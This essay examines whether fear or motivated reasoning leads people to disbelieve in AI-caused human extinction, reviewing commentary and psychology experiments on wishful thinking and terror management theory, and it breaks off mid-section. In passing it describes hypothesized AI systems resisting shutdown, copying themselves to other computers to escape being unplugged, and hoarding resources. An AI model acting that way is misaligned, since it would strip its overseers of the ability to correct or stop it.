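# Does fear make people disbelieve in human extinction from AI?

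## What does it mean to say that people disbelieve in AI catastrophe out of fear?

An AI catastrophe is an outcome in which artificial intelligence causes human extinction or permanently disempowers humanity. It could happen quickly if people lost control of a system more capable than they are. Broad and Metz, in *AI could possibly end humanity*, also describe a slower version, in which AI systems hoard the world's economic resources and leave people without food, housing or medicine. In an essay in Imagining the Digital Future (2026), one researcher expects that extinction, by one route or the other, could be more likely than not.

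Researchers who worry about AI catastrophe note that companies are trying to build systems smarter than any human. They argue that because these systems are trained and not designed part by part, no engineer can open one up and check its aims. A capable enough system with the wrong aims might resist being switched off, and people might not get a second try. International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* reports that Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, said in September 2026 that a 10% chance of AI killing everyone within a decade did not seem unreasonable, though he added that nobody knows how to estimate it. Other careful estimates are far lower. The Irish Times' *If AI has a ‘10% chance’ of killing us all by 2030* (2026) mentions a study in which 89 "superforecasters" (people with unusually good records of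 prediction) and other experts put the chance of extinction by AI at 0.38% by the end of the century.

Many people doubt the claim, and some who accept it think the doubters find the prospect too frightening or too demoralizing to accept. This hypothesis is also a criticism, since it implies that the doubters are not thinking clearly.

### The charge in the words of those who make it

PauseAI, a group that campaigns to halt the development of the most powerful AI systems, gives the fullest statement of this view in *The difficult psychology of existential risk*. It starts from the premise that the human mind "does not like receiving bad news" and names two main ways of coping, denial and compartmentalization (walling a belief off from the rest of one's thoughts). PauseAI explains criticism of the movement the same way, arguing that when people call the warnings industry hype or call the worried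 a cult, the main appeal of both explanations is that "they are comforting."

PauseAI's founder, Joep Meindertsma, discussed denial of AI risk with Igor Ivanov, a psychotherapist who treats people working on AI safety. Ivanov recalls his mother telling him that she wants to believe he is wrong about the risk, and concludes that a big part of denial is that "people believe what they want to believe." Both men acknowledge that they expect the worst, and that a pair of sceptics could probably find plenty of delusions on Meindertsma and Ivanov's side.

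In an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, a pseudonymous writer, A. Nobody, claims without such caution that people reject "the emotional consequences of the logic" and not the logic. The writer lists things doubters say, including that there are too many unknowns and that it is too soon to call anything inevitable, and classes them all as psychological defence mechanisms. But "there are too many unknowns" is an ordinary reason for doubting a forecast, and often a good one. If every objection counts as a symptom, a doubter has no way to show that the charge is mistaken. A reviewer in The Listener seems to have anticipated this problem. After listing several objections to the arguments of Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known advocate of the view that superhuman AI would kill everyone, the reviewer predicted that Yudkowsky would scorn them all as motivated reasoning.

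The mildest version of this claim also reached the most respectable audience. Shariatmadari (2025) reviewed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, for the Guardian. He pointed out that history is full of failed prophecies of doom, including one of Yudkowsky's own, then warned readers to watch for their own bias, because "we have every incentive to disbelieve them." That seems right, but people who have an incentive to disbelieve something may still disbelieve it for other reasons.

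Disbelieving in AI catastrophe out of fear is easy to confuse with denying how capable AI is. A VentureBeat article argues that the public has fallen into "AI denial" about the technology's capabilities, as a first stage of grief at the loss of human "cognitive supremacy." Louis Rosenberg, the head of an AI company, argued much the same elsewhere. In response, Mind Matters (2026) agreed that people play down scary realities all the time, but objected to calling this "denialism", which means rejecting established facts. The linguist Emily Bender replied in her newsletter, Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000, that critics like her are actively refusing a premise. This dispute is about how capable AI is, and a person can think AI enormously powerful and still expect humanity to survive it. The objection from Mind Matters applies with more force to extinction, though, since extinction by AI is a forecast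 and hasn't been established as fact.

### The causal chain

Anyone who makes the charge is committed to a sequence of events inside the doubter's head:

1. The person hears the claim that AI may kill or disempower everyone, and takes in what it means.
2. The claim frightens the person, or makes their plans and work seem pointless.
3. The person wants the feeling to go away.
4. Because of that wish, the person comes to think the claim false.

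People can fail to believe in AI catastrophe without ever having felt afraid of it. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) describes millions of people discovering, in September 2026, that leading AI researchers routinely estimate the probability of human extinction. Until then, those people had not been denying the claim, because they had never heard it. Others hear only a vague version and may dismiss it simply because nobody has explained how extinction would happen. Jacob Coxon, the researcher whose resignation from the AI company Anthropic set off that month's debate, conceded that it is "very difficult to convey specific scenarios", according to Gulf News' *A look at AI doomsday scenarios*.

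It is also unclear whether the claim frightens people at all. Wiggins (2026), in *Why Doesn’t the Risk of AI Wiping Out Humanity Feel More Frightening?*, imagines a new form of nuclear power with a 10% chance of killing everyone within fifty years. He expects that most people would refuse it, and he is struck that similar odds for AI provoke nothing like that reaction. PauseAI's own account notes that superintelligent AI triggers none of the fears that evolution gave people, such as the fear of heights or of animals with sharp teeth. It also reports that most people begin with ridicule and disbelief, and that fear often arrives only after long thought. If that is the usual order, the disbelief comes before the fear that is supposed to cause it. A defender could answer that people sense the threat dimly and turn away before the fear registers. Perhaps they do, but showing this would take evidence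 beyond the visible reactions PauseAI describes.

Meindertsma's own history doesn't fit the chain either. He thought about AI safety for about seven years, and believed in the danger, without feeling scared. He became frightened only after he had seen GPT-4 and pictured how things could go wrong in his own life, but he kept believing. He is only one man, and an activist, so his response to fear may be unusual.

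People who feel afraid may not try to get rid of the fear, or may do so without disbelieving in the danger. Senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell" within about two days of Coxon's resignation, as part of what Fortune (2026) describes as an immediate response from both parties. A politician's public words are weak evidence of his private feelings, but they show that someone can call a danger frightening and still take it seriously. Meindertsma mentions two ways of coping without disbelief: deciding that replacement by machines would be a good thing, and joining a campaign.

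The last step, from wishing the claim were false to thinking it is false, can also fail. Many people tell Meindertsma that he may be right but that they would rather not go into it because it sounds so bad. They are avoiding the subject, but nothing they say suggests that they have come to think the danger is unreal. Ivanov's mother wanted to believe that he was wrong, but people often can't make themselves believe what they want to.

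Even where all four steps take place, fear may explain very little, because the person had enough reasons to disbelieve without it. Oren Etzioni, the founding chief executive of the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, told Broad and Metz that "we are very far away" from such systems and that he worries more about an escaped virus. Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, argues that the AI industry itself imposed the story of extinction on the public. Both may be wrong, but their reasons would appeal to someone who felt no fear. In *Facing AI extinction* (New Scientist, 2023), an AI researcher who does worry about extinction blamed his colleagues' indifference mainly on culture and history: after several cycles of hype, most of them had stopped asking what would happen if they succeeded. PauseAI also lists causes other than fear of the danger, such as the fact that every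 past prediction of the end of the world has failed and that most new technologies have turned out well. The charge that fear caused a person's disbelief holds only if the same person, given equally good evidence for a conclusion that was not frightening, would have accepted it.

### Fear, grief and demoralization

"Fear" covers several states, which may not have the same effects. In the narrow sense, fear is a reaction to a definite threat that seems close. Anxiety is a more diffuse unease about something that may or may not happen. Dread is the heavy expectation of something terrible that one cannot control, and risk researchers use the word for hazards that people perceive as uncontrollable, catastrophic and fatal. Demoralization is a loss of reasons to plan or work, and it can set in without alarm. The Irish Times raised this problem in a headline that asked whether to keep paying into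 a pension.

People also differ in what they fear. Ivanov says that most of his clients from the AI safety community are anxious about the risk, but about different aspects of it. Some fear dying young. Some fear for their children or fear the loss of everything they will leave behind, which is closer to grief than to fear for oneself. Others believe their work matters a great deal and are too anxious to do it. Meindertsma compares his worst period, when he cried every few days for perhaps two months, to the grief that follows a terminal diagnosis.

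These differences affect what the charge predicts. If people disbelieve because they fear their own deaths, then someone of eighty-five should have little trouble accepting that AI will end humanity in 2090, because she will be dead by then anyway. If they disbelieve because of grief for others, her age should matter much less, and a grandmother might resist the idea more than a childless man of thirty. If they disbelieve because the idea demoralizes them, they should resist it less when they have something useful to do. Meindertsma likewise thinks that people can take in the idea more easily once they see that they could help bring about a pause.

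### Motivated reasoning and honest mistakes

Motivated reasoning is reasoning influenced by a wish to reach a particular conclusion, not only by a wish to be accurate. One result is wishful thinking, in which people judge a bad outcome less likely, or a good one more likely, than their evidence supports because they want that to be true. People can also arrive at the same belief through an honest mistake.

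Suppose two people both say that AI cannot be dangerous because someone can always pull the plug. The first has never heard the reply that a capable system might copy itself to other computers beforehand. When he hears it, he is troubled and reconsiders. The second hears the same reply and immediately switches to another reason not to worry, then another. She demands proof from anyone who warns her but accepts reassurance from a headline. This double standard is the mark of motivated reasoning, and it shows only in how she handles evidence over time, because she and the first person started with the same opinion.

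Showing that someone's reasoning is motivated would also not show that fear is the motive. Money, professional pride and loyalty to friends can bias judgment too. The AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says he was slow to worry because it is hard to accept that one's life's work might be dangerous. The philosopher Carissa Véliz told The Irish Times that predictions in general are "wishful", but she suspects there are many reasons why some people take the odds more seriously than others, including their sense of history and their understanding of the limits of prediction. Whether a suspect cause makes a belief false is a separate question.

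### Four responses that people call denial

Much of the argument over "denial" is confused because people use the word for four different responses. Here are four invented people who have read the same article about AI and extinction.

- Marta thinks it over on the train home and decides that the chance is about one in ten thousand. She judges the danger unlikely.
- Owen closes the page after two paragraphs and mutes the topic on his phone. Asked for the odds, he says that he has no idea and would like to talk about something else. He refuses to think about it.
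- Priya puts the chance at 15% and says so in the tone she would use for tomorrow's weather. She feels nothing about it.
- Luis also says 15%, and it keeps him awake. In the morning he goes to work, asks a chatbot to tidy up a report and never writes to his representative. He believes in the danger and does not act.

Only Marta disbelieves. Denial, strictly speaking, means rejecting a claim about a danger. Owen's response is better called avoidance, which means keeping one's attention away from a danger, whatever one believes. Marta's disbelief may not be motivated at all, since she may just have weighed the arguments and found them weak.

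Most of the recent commentary is about people like Owen, Priya and Luis. Oliver (2026), in *If AI could destroy us, why aren’t we screaming?*, writes that some threats are so big that "we simply act as if they aren't there", but he accepts the experts' warnings himself. The Indian Express' *AI can kill humanity in a decade?* compares the public to a smoker who keeps smoking despite knowing the harm. Mounk, in *The Peculiar Persistence of the AI Denialists*, accuses others of being in denial about AI's importance but admits that he finds it hard to act on his own conviction.

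Yudkowsky and Soares describe something close to Priya's state in *Making Sense of the Death Race*, part of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They find a "missing mood" in technology executives who say, without grief or horror, that AI may well end the world. They guess that these people accept the argument in the abstract but do not expect its conclusion to happen to them. They also doubt that all of their psychological explanations are necessary, since people have often done profitable and self-destructive things before.

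SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) cites an October 2025 YouGov poll of 1,770 American adults, in which 53% said AI was somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity. A survey answer shows only a shallow kind of belief, but the result is still hard to reconcile with the idea that most people cannot bear to consider the possibility.

The same confusion can occur in research. Emslie (2025) lists "mortality avoidance" among the barriers that keep the public from engaging with stories of extinction, and reports a test of messages about AI on 1,063 people. Of the themes tested, existential risk mobilized people least, well behind jobs and children. But Marta, Owen, Priya and Luis would all have failed to mobilize, each for a different reason, so the result cannot show that fear made anyone disbelieve.

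### Three hypotheses

The charge is one of three possibilities about what fear does to belief in a danger.

The first possibility is that fear lowers belief in AI catastrophe, which must be true if people disbelieve out of fear. If two people have the same evidence and one is made more afraid, that person should, on average, give catastrophe a lower probability.

Fear may also raise belief. A frightened person may take the fear as a sign of danger, or may notice threats that a calm person would miss. James Hammitt, who directs the Harvard Center for Risk Analysis, told Broad and Metz that people fear new risks more than familiar ones, and that AI causes great concern because people don't understand it or feel in control of it. Sceptics who attribute belief in AI catastrophe to anxiety or a need for meaning rely on an effect in this direction.

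Or fear may have no consistent effect on belief. It might make some people believe more and others less, depending on who they are and whether they think they can do anything about the risk. It might also change what people pay attention to and how they act, but not how likely they think catastrophe is.

Simple surveys will struggle to show whether fear causes disbelief. People who think AI will probably kill them have good reason to be afraid, so fear and belief should be correlated even if fear doesn't affect belief. And if denial works, people in denial feel calm and will answer a questionnaire just as people who were never worried would. Better evidence comes from experiments that change how frightened people are while holding their information fixed, or from studies that follow the same people over time.

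## Can fear make a bad outcome seem less likely?

Psychologists and economists have run experiments, none of them about AI, that vary how frightened people are while keeping the evidence the same. They threatened people with electric shocks or small losses of money, then checked whether the threat made people think the bad outcome was less likely. It sometimes did, mostly when the evidence was ambiguous. These experiments bear on the last step of the charge, that wishing a claim were false leads people to think it is false.

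### How a wish gets into reasoning

Kunda (1990), in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, explained how wanting something to be true might help a person believe it. On her account, people who want to reach a certain conclusion try to build a case for it that would persuade a neutral observer, and they accept the conclusion only if the case seems good enough. The case is biased because they recall facts and apply rules of evidence that support the conclusion, without realizing that they know enough to argue the opposite.

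In one set of experiments that Kunda reviewed, researchers led some people to think introversion was desirable and others to think extraversion was. The first group recalled more occasions when they had been introverted than the second group did, and recalled them faster. But the effect was limited. Extraverts who heard that introversion was desirable rated themselves as less extraverted than extraverts who heard the opposite, but still as much more extraverted than introverts rated themselves.

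People also scrutinize unwelcome evidence more harshly. Kunda gave people an article claiming that caffeine was dangerous for women. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine found the article less convincing than women who consumed little. Heavy and light consumers among the men didn't differ, which suggests that the gap among women wasn't due to heavy consumers already having different opinions about caffeine. There was also no gap among women when the article described the risk as minor. In a later study, readers with a reason to disbelieve some research on caffeine rated its methods as less sound than other readers did, but they could still tell its strong points from its weak ones.

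Kunda suspected that when people want a particular answer, a strong wish to be accurate might make their bias worse, because they would put the extra effort into justifying that answer. In 1990 she knew of no serious attempt to test this.

Kunda also thought that an unpleasant feeling might trigger the process. People who freely argue for something they oppose tend to shift their opinions towards what they said, but in one experiment a tranquilizer prevented the shift. She suggested that people take the feeling as a sign that they have something to worry about, and then look for reasons why the worry is unfounded. If fear works this way, it could plausibly make people disbelieve in human extinction from AI. However, the people in those experiments were worried about having been foolish, not about dying.

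### What optimism costs

Economists describe wishful thinking as a trade-off. Expecting something bad is unpleasant in itself, so a more optimistic belief brings comfort, but a false belief can lead to bad decisions. In *Anticipatory Anxiety and Wishful Thinking*, Engelmann, Lebreton and colleagues (2024) built a simple model of this trade-off, based on earlier models, and tested it.

Imagine someone who briefly sees a striped pattern on a screen and has to say whether it leans left or right. She knows that if it leans right, she may get an electric shock. In the model, she first forms an honest belief about which way it leaned. She then shifts that belief in the comforting direction until any further shift would cost her more than it relieved. The size of the resulting bias is

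W = 2σqZ / (M + 2λ)

where:

- W is wishful thinking: how much more confident she is in the correct answer when that answer means safety than when it means a possible shock.
- σ (sigma) is how much weight she gives to anxiety about what is coming.
- q is the probability of a shock if the pattern is the threatening kind.
- Z is how bad the shock would be for her.
- M is the prize for judging the pattern accurately.
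- λ (lambda) is the mental cost of deceiving herself, which rises as the evidence gets clearer.

Suppose σ = 0.5, q = 1/3, Z = 6, M = 4 and λ = 3. The top of the fraction is 2 × 0.5 × 1/3 × 6 = 2 and the bottom is 4 + 2 × 3 = 10, so W = 0.20. If her honest confidence in the correct answer was 70%, she ends up 80% confident when that answer is safe and 60% confident when it is threatening. If the pattern is easier to see, so that λ rises to 8, the bottom becomes 20 and W falls to 0.10. She then ends up 75% confident when the correct answer is safe and 65% confident when it is threatening.

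Under the model, people should also be more honest with themselves when the prize is bigger and less honest when the threat is worse. In the first example, raising M from 4 to 14 would halve the bias, as the clearer pattern did, while doubling Z instead would double the bias to 0.40. The implication about threats may appeal to people who make the charge, since extinction is about the largest Z anyone can name.

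### Shocks, losses and striped patterns

In the first experiment, 60 people in Amsterdam sat with one wrist wired to a device that gave mild electric shocks. Each person set the strength beforehand, at a level they rated 7 to 9 out of 10 for pain. A tilted grating appeared on a screen for 150 milliseconds, and they reported which way it leaned and how sure they were. One direction was threatening because when the grating leaned that way, a shock followed one time in three, at some point within about eight seconds. Their answers did not affect the shocks, and they earned money for accuracy, so it was in their interest to report what they saw. The threatening direction also changed during the session, so a habit of answering "left" could not produce the result.

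The other experiments took place online and used losses of money instead of shocks. In all, 1,714 people took part.

| Experiment | People | Threat | Task | Fall in accuracy on threatening patterns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | Electric shock | Tilt of one grating | 4.1 points |
| 2 | 221 | Loss of £0.10 or £5 | Tilt of one grating | 16.6 points |
| 3 | 426 | Loss of £1 | Overall tilt of eight gratings in a row | 4.3 points |
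| 4 | 407 | Loss of £1 | Majority colour among 100 dots | 8.5 points |
| 5 | 600 | Loss of £0.50, or a missed gain of £0.50 | Tilt of one grating | About 14 points for losses; about 5 points the other way for gains |

In the first four experiments, people averaged 78.1% accuracy on harmless patterns and 69.8% on threatening ones. Random guessing would give 50%, so the threat reduced their advantage over chance by nearly a third.

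The bias doesn't seem to come from participants thinking that answering "safe" would protect them. Asked afterwards what determined the losses, 81% correctly named the pattern rather than their own answers, and they were about as biased as the rest. Stress also seems unlikely to explain the results, because it should have made people clearly less accurate under threat. In the second experiment, their overall accuracy was only slightly higher in rounds where they had nothing to lose, and in the fourth it was almost the same. Compared with those rounds, they did worse when the true answer was threatening and better when it was safe, as one would expect if they leaned towards the comforting answer.

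Ambiguity increased the effect in each of the first four experiments, as the model implies. With electric shocks, the gap was about 2.4 points for the easiest gratings and about 8 for the hardest.

The data did not support the model's two predictions about stakes. In the second experiment, participants reported more anxiety about losing £5 than about losing £0.10 (an average of 4.15 against 3.39 on a five-point scale), but their wishful thinking rose by only 2.7 points, which could be due to chance. Making the bonus for accuracy up to 200 times larger also had little effect. In the first three experiments, people offered a large bonus took longer and, where the researchers asked, said they concentrated harder, but they were no more accurate and no less biased.

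Bonuses reduced wishful thinking only in the fourth experiment, where people had up to forty seconds to look at the dots and could count them. A larger bonus reduced it among those who sometimes counted. Those who always counted were right 88% of the time and showed little bias. The bonus seems to have worked by getting people to collect better evidence, not by making self-deception too expensive.

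Engelmann and colleagues therefore propose a revised model, in which people can deceive themselves without difficulty up to a certain point but not beyond it, and clearer evidence brings that point closer. In this model, making a prospect more horrible doesn't automatically make people more biased about it. An experiment with £5 doesn't support the assumption that people must resist the idea of extinction more than any other idea because nothing could be worse, though it can't refute that assumption either.

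The fifth experiment tested whether the threat of a loss causes wishful thinking that the hope of a gain does not. Half of the participants began with £16 and lost 50p whenever one kind of pattern appeared. The other half gained 50p whenever one kind appeared, so both groups could expect to finish with £8. People facing losses reported more anxiety and showed wishful thinking of about 14 points. People hoping for gains showed none and leaned slightly towards the disappointing answer.

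This is the paper's best evidence that a negative emotion drives the effect, but it isn't decisive. People hoping for a gain may have been hedging, since answering "no gain" would earn them an accuracy bonus if the gain didn't arrive. Consistent with this, the lean towards the disappointing answer was smaller among people who described themselves as fond of risk. People who reported more anxiety also showed somewhat more wishful thinking, but the correlation was weak.

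People also differed, so the same prospect may lead one person to lower their estimate of its likelihood and another to raise it. In an earlier working paper on the shock experiment, Engelmann, Lebreton and colleagues (2019) reported that about 63% of participants leaned towards the comforting answer, but only 8 of the 60 did so consistently enough for the tendency to be clear in their individual results. Some leaned towards the threatening answer. One reason may be defensive pessimism, the habit of expecting the worst to make disappointment easier to bear. In the later experiments, people who described themselves this way tended to show less wishful thinking, although the link was clear only after the researchers excluded participants who had trouble following the instructions.

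### Predictions and probabilities

Earlier laboratory experiments on wishful thinking had mixed results. *The Influence of Outcome Desirability on Optimism* (Krizan and Windschitl, 2007) reviewed experiments in which researchers varied how much people wanted an outcome they could not control. It left out the many surveys showing that people expect what they hope for. Before the 1932 presidential election, for example, 93% of Roosevelt's supporters expected him to win, while 73% of Hoover's supporters expected Hoover to win. Hope may have influenced those expectations, but some voters may have backed Roosevelt because they already expected him to win.

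Many of the experiments used playing cards. In a 1951 study, children who knew how many picture cards were in a pack said whether they expected to draw one. When one card in ten was a picture, almost half of the children expected to draw one if it would win them a point, but none did if it would lose them a point. Adults who played the same game in a 1953 study showed a much smaller difference.

Krizan and Windschitl pooled 12 samples of adults and found that the odds of predicting an outcome were 2.26 times as high when people wanted it as when they didn't. When researchers asked for a probability or a level of confidence instead, the effect disappeared, with a standardized difference of 0.01, where 0.2 counts as small. The difference was 0.20 in five samples that judged the likelihood of more natural events.

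People can predict what they want without thinking it any more likely. In *The desirability bias in predictions*, Windschitl, Smith and colleagues (2010) ran five experiments that supported an explanation they call biased guessing. When a question feels like a toss-up and people have to answer it anyway, they choose the answer they like.

The same thing could happen in a survey about AI. A man who says "no" when a pollster asks whether AI will destroy humanity may be choosing the nicer answer to a question he feels unable to judge. The bias might disappear if the pollster asked for a percentage, and it would be hard to call his first answer denial.

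Biased guessing might also explain the results of the experiments with striped patterns, since participants had to choose between "left" and "right". The shock experiment partly addresses this doubt. Its participants also stated how confident they were, under a payment rule that rewarded honesty, and the threat affected their confidence about as much as their accuracy. The effect was small in absolute terms. On average, participants put the chance that they had seen a threatening pattern at 48.6%, when the true figure was 50%.

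Engelmann and colleagues think earlier experiments found so little because almost all of them offered people something to gain. If that is right, the older null results are weaker evidence than they seem against the claim that fear makes people disbelieve in human extinction from AI, because that claim is about dread rather than hope.

### Do people discount bad news?

Researchers also disagree about how people revise their beliefs when they learn something unwelcome. Tali Sharot and colleagues asked people to estimate their own chances of various misfortunes, told them how common each one was, and then asked again. People seemed to revise their estimates more after good news than after bad. This looks like motivated reasoning, in which people hold unwelcome evidence to a stricter standard.

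Critics, including Shah and colleagues in 2016, replied that people with no bias could produce this pattern. One problem is that researchers can mistake good news for bad. Suppose a woman believes that the average risk of lung cancer is 20%, and puts her own at 5% because she doesn't smoke. She then learns that the average is 15%. A researcher who compares 15% with her 5% will record this as bad news, but for her it is mildly good news, so she sensibly keeps her estimate or lowers it. In the data, she appears to have ignored a warning. Burton and colleagues later found that people revised their estimates in the same lopsided way for life events that were neither good nor bad, where wishful thinking could hardly be the cause.

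Even if the asymmetry is real, fear may remove it. Garrett, Sharot and colleagues reported in 2018 that people who felt threatened took in bad news better than people who didn't. They found this both in a laboratory, where they induced the threat, and among firefighters on duty. If that result carried over to AI, a frightened person would be more willing to accept a warning, which is the opposite of what the charge requires.

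Garrett and colleagues measured revision with the method the critics dispute, so the same doubts apply to their findings. The result may also be compatible with the shock experiment. Garrett's laboratory threat was unrelated to the misfortunes people were judging, whereas the people in Amsterdam were judging the thing that might hurt them. Someone who is anxious for other reasons may pay more attention to warnings in general, while someone whose peace of mind depends on one belief may protect that belief.

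### Not wanting to know

Huntington's disease is an inherited, fatal brain disorder, and a genetic test can tell people at risk whether they carry the mutation that causes it. Oster and colleagues (2013) found that people at risk were optimistic before testing and reluctant to take the test. Huntington's is more like AI catastrophe than a striped pattern is, since it is deadly and may be years away. But no experiment varied these people's reasons for hope, so, as Engelmann and colleagues point out, their optimism may not have come from wishful thinking or a desire to avoid anxiety.

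The economist Ran Spiegler saw a problem with models in which people choose comforting beliefs. If people can believe what suits them, they have no need to avoid a test, because they could take it and dismiss the result. In their working paper, Engelmann and colleagues answer that clear evidence is harder to dismiss, so a person who wants to stay hopeful has a reason to keep the evidence vague. In the worked example, clearer evidence cut the bias in half.

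Avoidance could turn into disbelief. Owen, who mutes the topic of AI on his phone, has no opinion about the odds today. After several years of missing the best arguments for AI catastrophe, he may come to think it unlikely, and this might be his honest judgment of the evidence he has let himself see. Fear would then have caused his disbelief even though he never weighed an argument unfairly. It is unclear how often this happens, since people need much less reason to skip an article about AI than to refuse a medical test.

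### An eight-second wait and a danger decades away

Some features of the AI debate should leave more room for wishful thinking than the laboratory experiments did. The evidence is far more ambiguous than a faint tilt, and no amount of effort will settle the question the way counting dots does. Private citizens' opinions will also hardly affect whether humanity survives, so they have little practical reason to get the answer right. This puts M close to zero in the original model.

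Krizan and Windschitl suggest that wishes may influence forecasts less than other judgments because people know that events will show whether they were right, and they don't want to be wrong or disappointed. That restraint is weak for predictions about extinction, because anyone who wrongly predicts that AI won't kill everyone won't be alive afterward to face the mistake.

Other differences make the experiments weaker evidence for the charge. The participants in Amsterdam had already felt the shock, and they knew that the next one would come within seconds or not at all. Nobody has experienced an AI catastrophe, and one that may be decades away might not make people anxious enough to deceive themselves. A shock to the wrist is also very different from death, and psychologists have studied reminders of death separately. Engelmann and colleagues suggest future research on the length of the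 wait. They also ask whether people would deceive themselves less if they could pay to prevent the bad outcome. Nobody in their experiments could do so, whereas people who worry about AI can at least campaign.

The mental process may differ as well. The working paper describes the self-deception with the gratings as instantaneous, which left little room for motivated reasoning. People form opinions about AI over months or years, through argument, so they have more time to search selectively for reassurance, but other people also have time to point out what they have missed.

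The participants also judged alone which way each grating leaned, without hearing conflicting opinions from experts. People who can't assess the arguments about AI may defer to whichever experts they already trust, and that trust may have nothing to do with fear.

People often think that a rare misfortune is less likely to happen to them than to the average person. Kruger, in *Egocentrism and focalism*, attributes part of this error to attention rather than wishful thinking. People think about their own low chances and forget that the average person's chances are low too. This kind of optimism doesn't apply to human extinction, because everyone would share the danger.

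The effect of fear also depends on how likely the outcome seems to begin with. In the shock experiment, the threatening answer was true half the time, and in the card games wishes seemed to affect predictions most when the odds were even. Someone who starts out thinking that AI has a one-in-a-thousand chance of killing everyone has little comfort to gain from a lower estimate. The experiments fit better with people believing what they want to believe when the arguments on both sides seem about equally strong. They offer much less support for the idea that people see strong evidence of extinction and reject it out of fear, because clearer evidence made the bias smaller in all of the first four experiments.

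## Do reminders of death make people cling to comforting beliefs?

According to terror management theory, people hold on to their culture's beliefs and a sense of their own worth partly to keep the fear of death away. The theory gives a detailed account of how someone could dismiss the idea of AI catastrophe without noticing that they were afraid. Hundreds of published experiments seemed to support it, but large attempts to repeat its main finding have failed. It is also unclear whether the theory predicts disbelief in AI catastrophe.

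### A theory about the fear of death

In *The Denial of Death* (1973), Ernest Becker argued that people want to live but know that they will die, and that this knowledge could fill them with paralysing dread. According to Simply Psychology's *Terror Management Theory*, Becker thought people usually avoid this dread by devoting themselves to "immortality projects", systems of meaning that let them feel that some part of them will not perish.

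The social psychologists Jeff Greenberg, Tom Pyszczynski and Sheldon Solomon turned Becker's ideas into a testable theory, beginning with *The Causes and Consequences of a Need for Self-Esteem* (1986). They proposed that people hold off anxiety about death by believing in a cultural worldview, a set of shared beliefs about what the world is like and how to live in it. In this theory, people also need self-esteem, which comes from feeling that they meet the worldview's standards. Later versions add close relationships.

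A worldview also offers people a way to live on after death. In *Terror Management Theory and the COVID-19 Pandemic*, Pyszczynski, Lockett and colleagues (2021) distinguish literal immortality, such as heaven or reincarnation, from symbolic immortality, which people get by contributing to something that will outlast them, such as a family or a nation.

If worldviews protect people from anxiety about death, people who have just thought about death should defend their worldviews more strongly. Most experiments on the theory test the effects of being reminded of one's own death, which psychologists call "mortality salience".

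### How the experiments work

Goldenberg and colleagues ran a typical experiment in 2001. Rodríguez-Ferreiro, Barberia and colleagues repeated it with students in Barcelona (*Are we truly special and unique?*, 2019). The students thought they were taking part in two short, unrelated studies.

1. They filled in personality questionnaires, which helped to disguise the purpose of what came next.
2. Half of them wrote about the emotions that the thought of their own death aroused, and about what would happen to them as they physically died and afterwards. The other half answered similar questions about dental pain, so the researchers could separate the effect of death from the effect of thinking about something unpleasant.
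3. Everyone filled in a questionnaire about their mood. This also served as a delay, giving thoughts of death time to leave their attention.
4. In the supposed second study, everyone read an essay that described humans as different from other animals. They then rated the essay and its author on six scales from 1 to 9.

People who dislike the thought of dying as animals do may find it comforting to read that humans are special. So the theory predicts higher ratings from the students who wrote about death.

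The delay matters because the theory includes two kinds of defence. While people are consciously thinking about death, they use direct ("proximal") defences. They may push the thought away, tell themselves they are not vulnerable, or resolve to live more healthily. Once their attention has moved on but death is still at the back of their minds, they turn to worldview ("distal") defence, which need not have any logical connection with death. For example, they might warm to someone who praises their country.

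Pyszczynski and colleagues see both kinds of defence in the response to COVID-19. Some people defended themselves directly by comparing the virus to seasonal flu or deciding that it killed only the old. Others washed their hands and kept their distance, which was also a direct defence, but a sensible one. Pyszczynski and colleagues think that background thoughts of death also widened the political divide over the virus, because liberals and conservatives each became more committed to their own side.

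### What the theory implies about extinction

A woman dying of cancer can take comfort in knowing that her daughter, or the school where she taught, will outlast her. Human extinction would destroy these and every other source of symbolic immortality, so under the theory it should be more threatening than an ordinary death. This might also explain why a woman of eighty-five would resist the idea that AI will end humanity in 2090, even though she expects to die long before then.

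The idea that fear makes people disbelieve in extinction from AI fits fairly well with the direct defences. Someone who has just read that AI may kill everyone could feel better by deciding that it won't happen, or won't happen for a century. Someone afraid of a virus can wash her hands, but private citizens can do almost nothing to protect themselves from a superhuman AI, so denial and distraction may be the easiest direct defences available.

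Worldview defence could strengthen or weaken belief in AI catastrophe. After a reminder of death, an engineer who sees his work as part of humanity's progress should become more attached to his faith in technology, and so more doubtful about catastrophe. A campaigner whose friends and self-respect come from having recognized the danger of AI early should become more alarmed. For someone who thinks of AI systems as humanity's heirs, extinction may not threaten symbolic immortality at all, since the machines could carry human culture forward.

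This makes the theory very hard to test on beliefs about AI catastrophe. If reminders of death made people more doubtful, a supporter of the theory could say that people were defending their faith in progress. If the reminders made people more alarmed, the supporter could say that people were defending a worldview in which the danger is real. If nothing changed on average, the two effects might have cancelled out. Pyszczynski and colleagues make a similarly broad claim about COVID-19, that fear of death helps to drive people's attitudes whether they regard the virus as a major threat or a minor inconvenience. The theory could therefore be used to explain away belief in AI catastrophe as well as doubt about it.

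If people stay calm after a reminder of death, that doesn't count against the theory either. In Barcelona, students who wrote about death reported only slightly more negative feelings than those who wrote about dental pain, and the difference could easily have been chance. A critic might conclude that the death questions frightened nobody, but a defender can reply that the students' psychological defences kept the fear down.

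A fairer test would measure each person's worldview beforehand and predict which way that person would move. Researchers have tried something similar with social norms, predicting that people reminded of death will follow whichever norm is on their minds. Schindler, Hildard and colleagues (2022) combined 64 results of this kind in *Do Salient Social Norms Moderate Mortality Salience Effects?* The average effect was 0.34 standard deviations (a measure of how much people's scores typically vary) in the predicted direction. Different corrections for selective publication gave estimates from −0.36 to 0.15, so these results give little reason to think that researchers can reliably predict the direction.

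### Attempts to repeat the experiments

In 2010, Burke and colleagues reviewed 277 studies of mortality salience (reminders of death) and found an average correlation of r = .35, a medium-to-large effect. But journals prefer to publish successful experiments, and if the failures stay unpublished, the published average will be too high. When Rodríguez-Ferreiro and colleagues corrected the same data for this, the average fell to .22.

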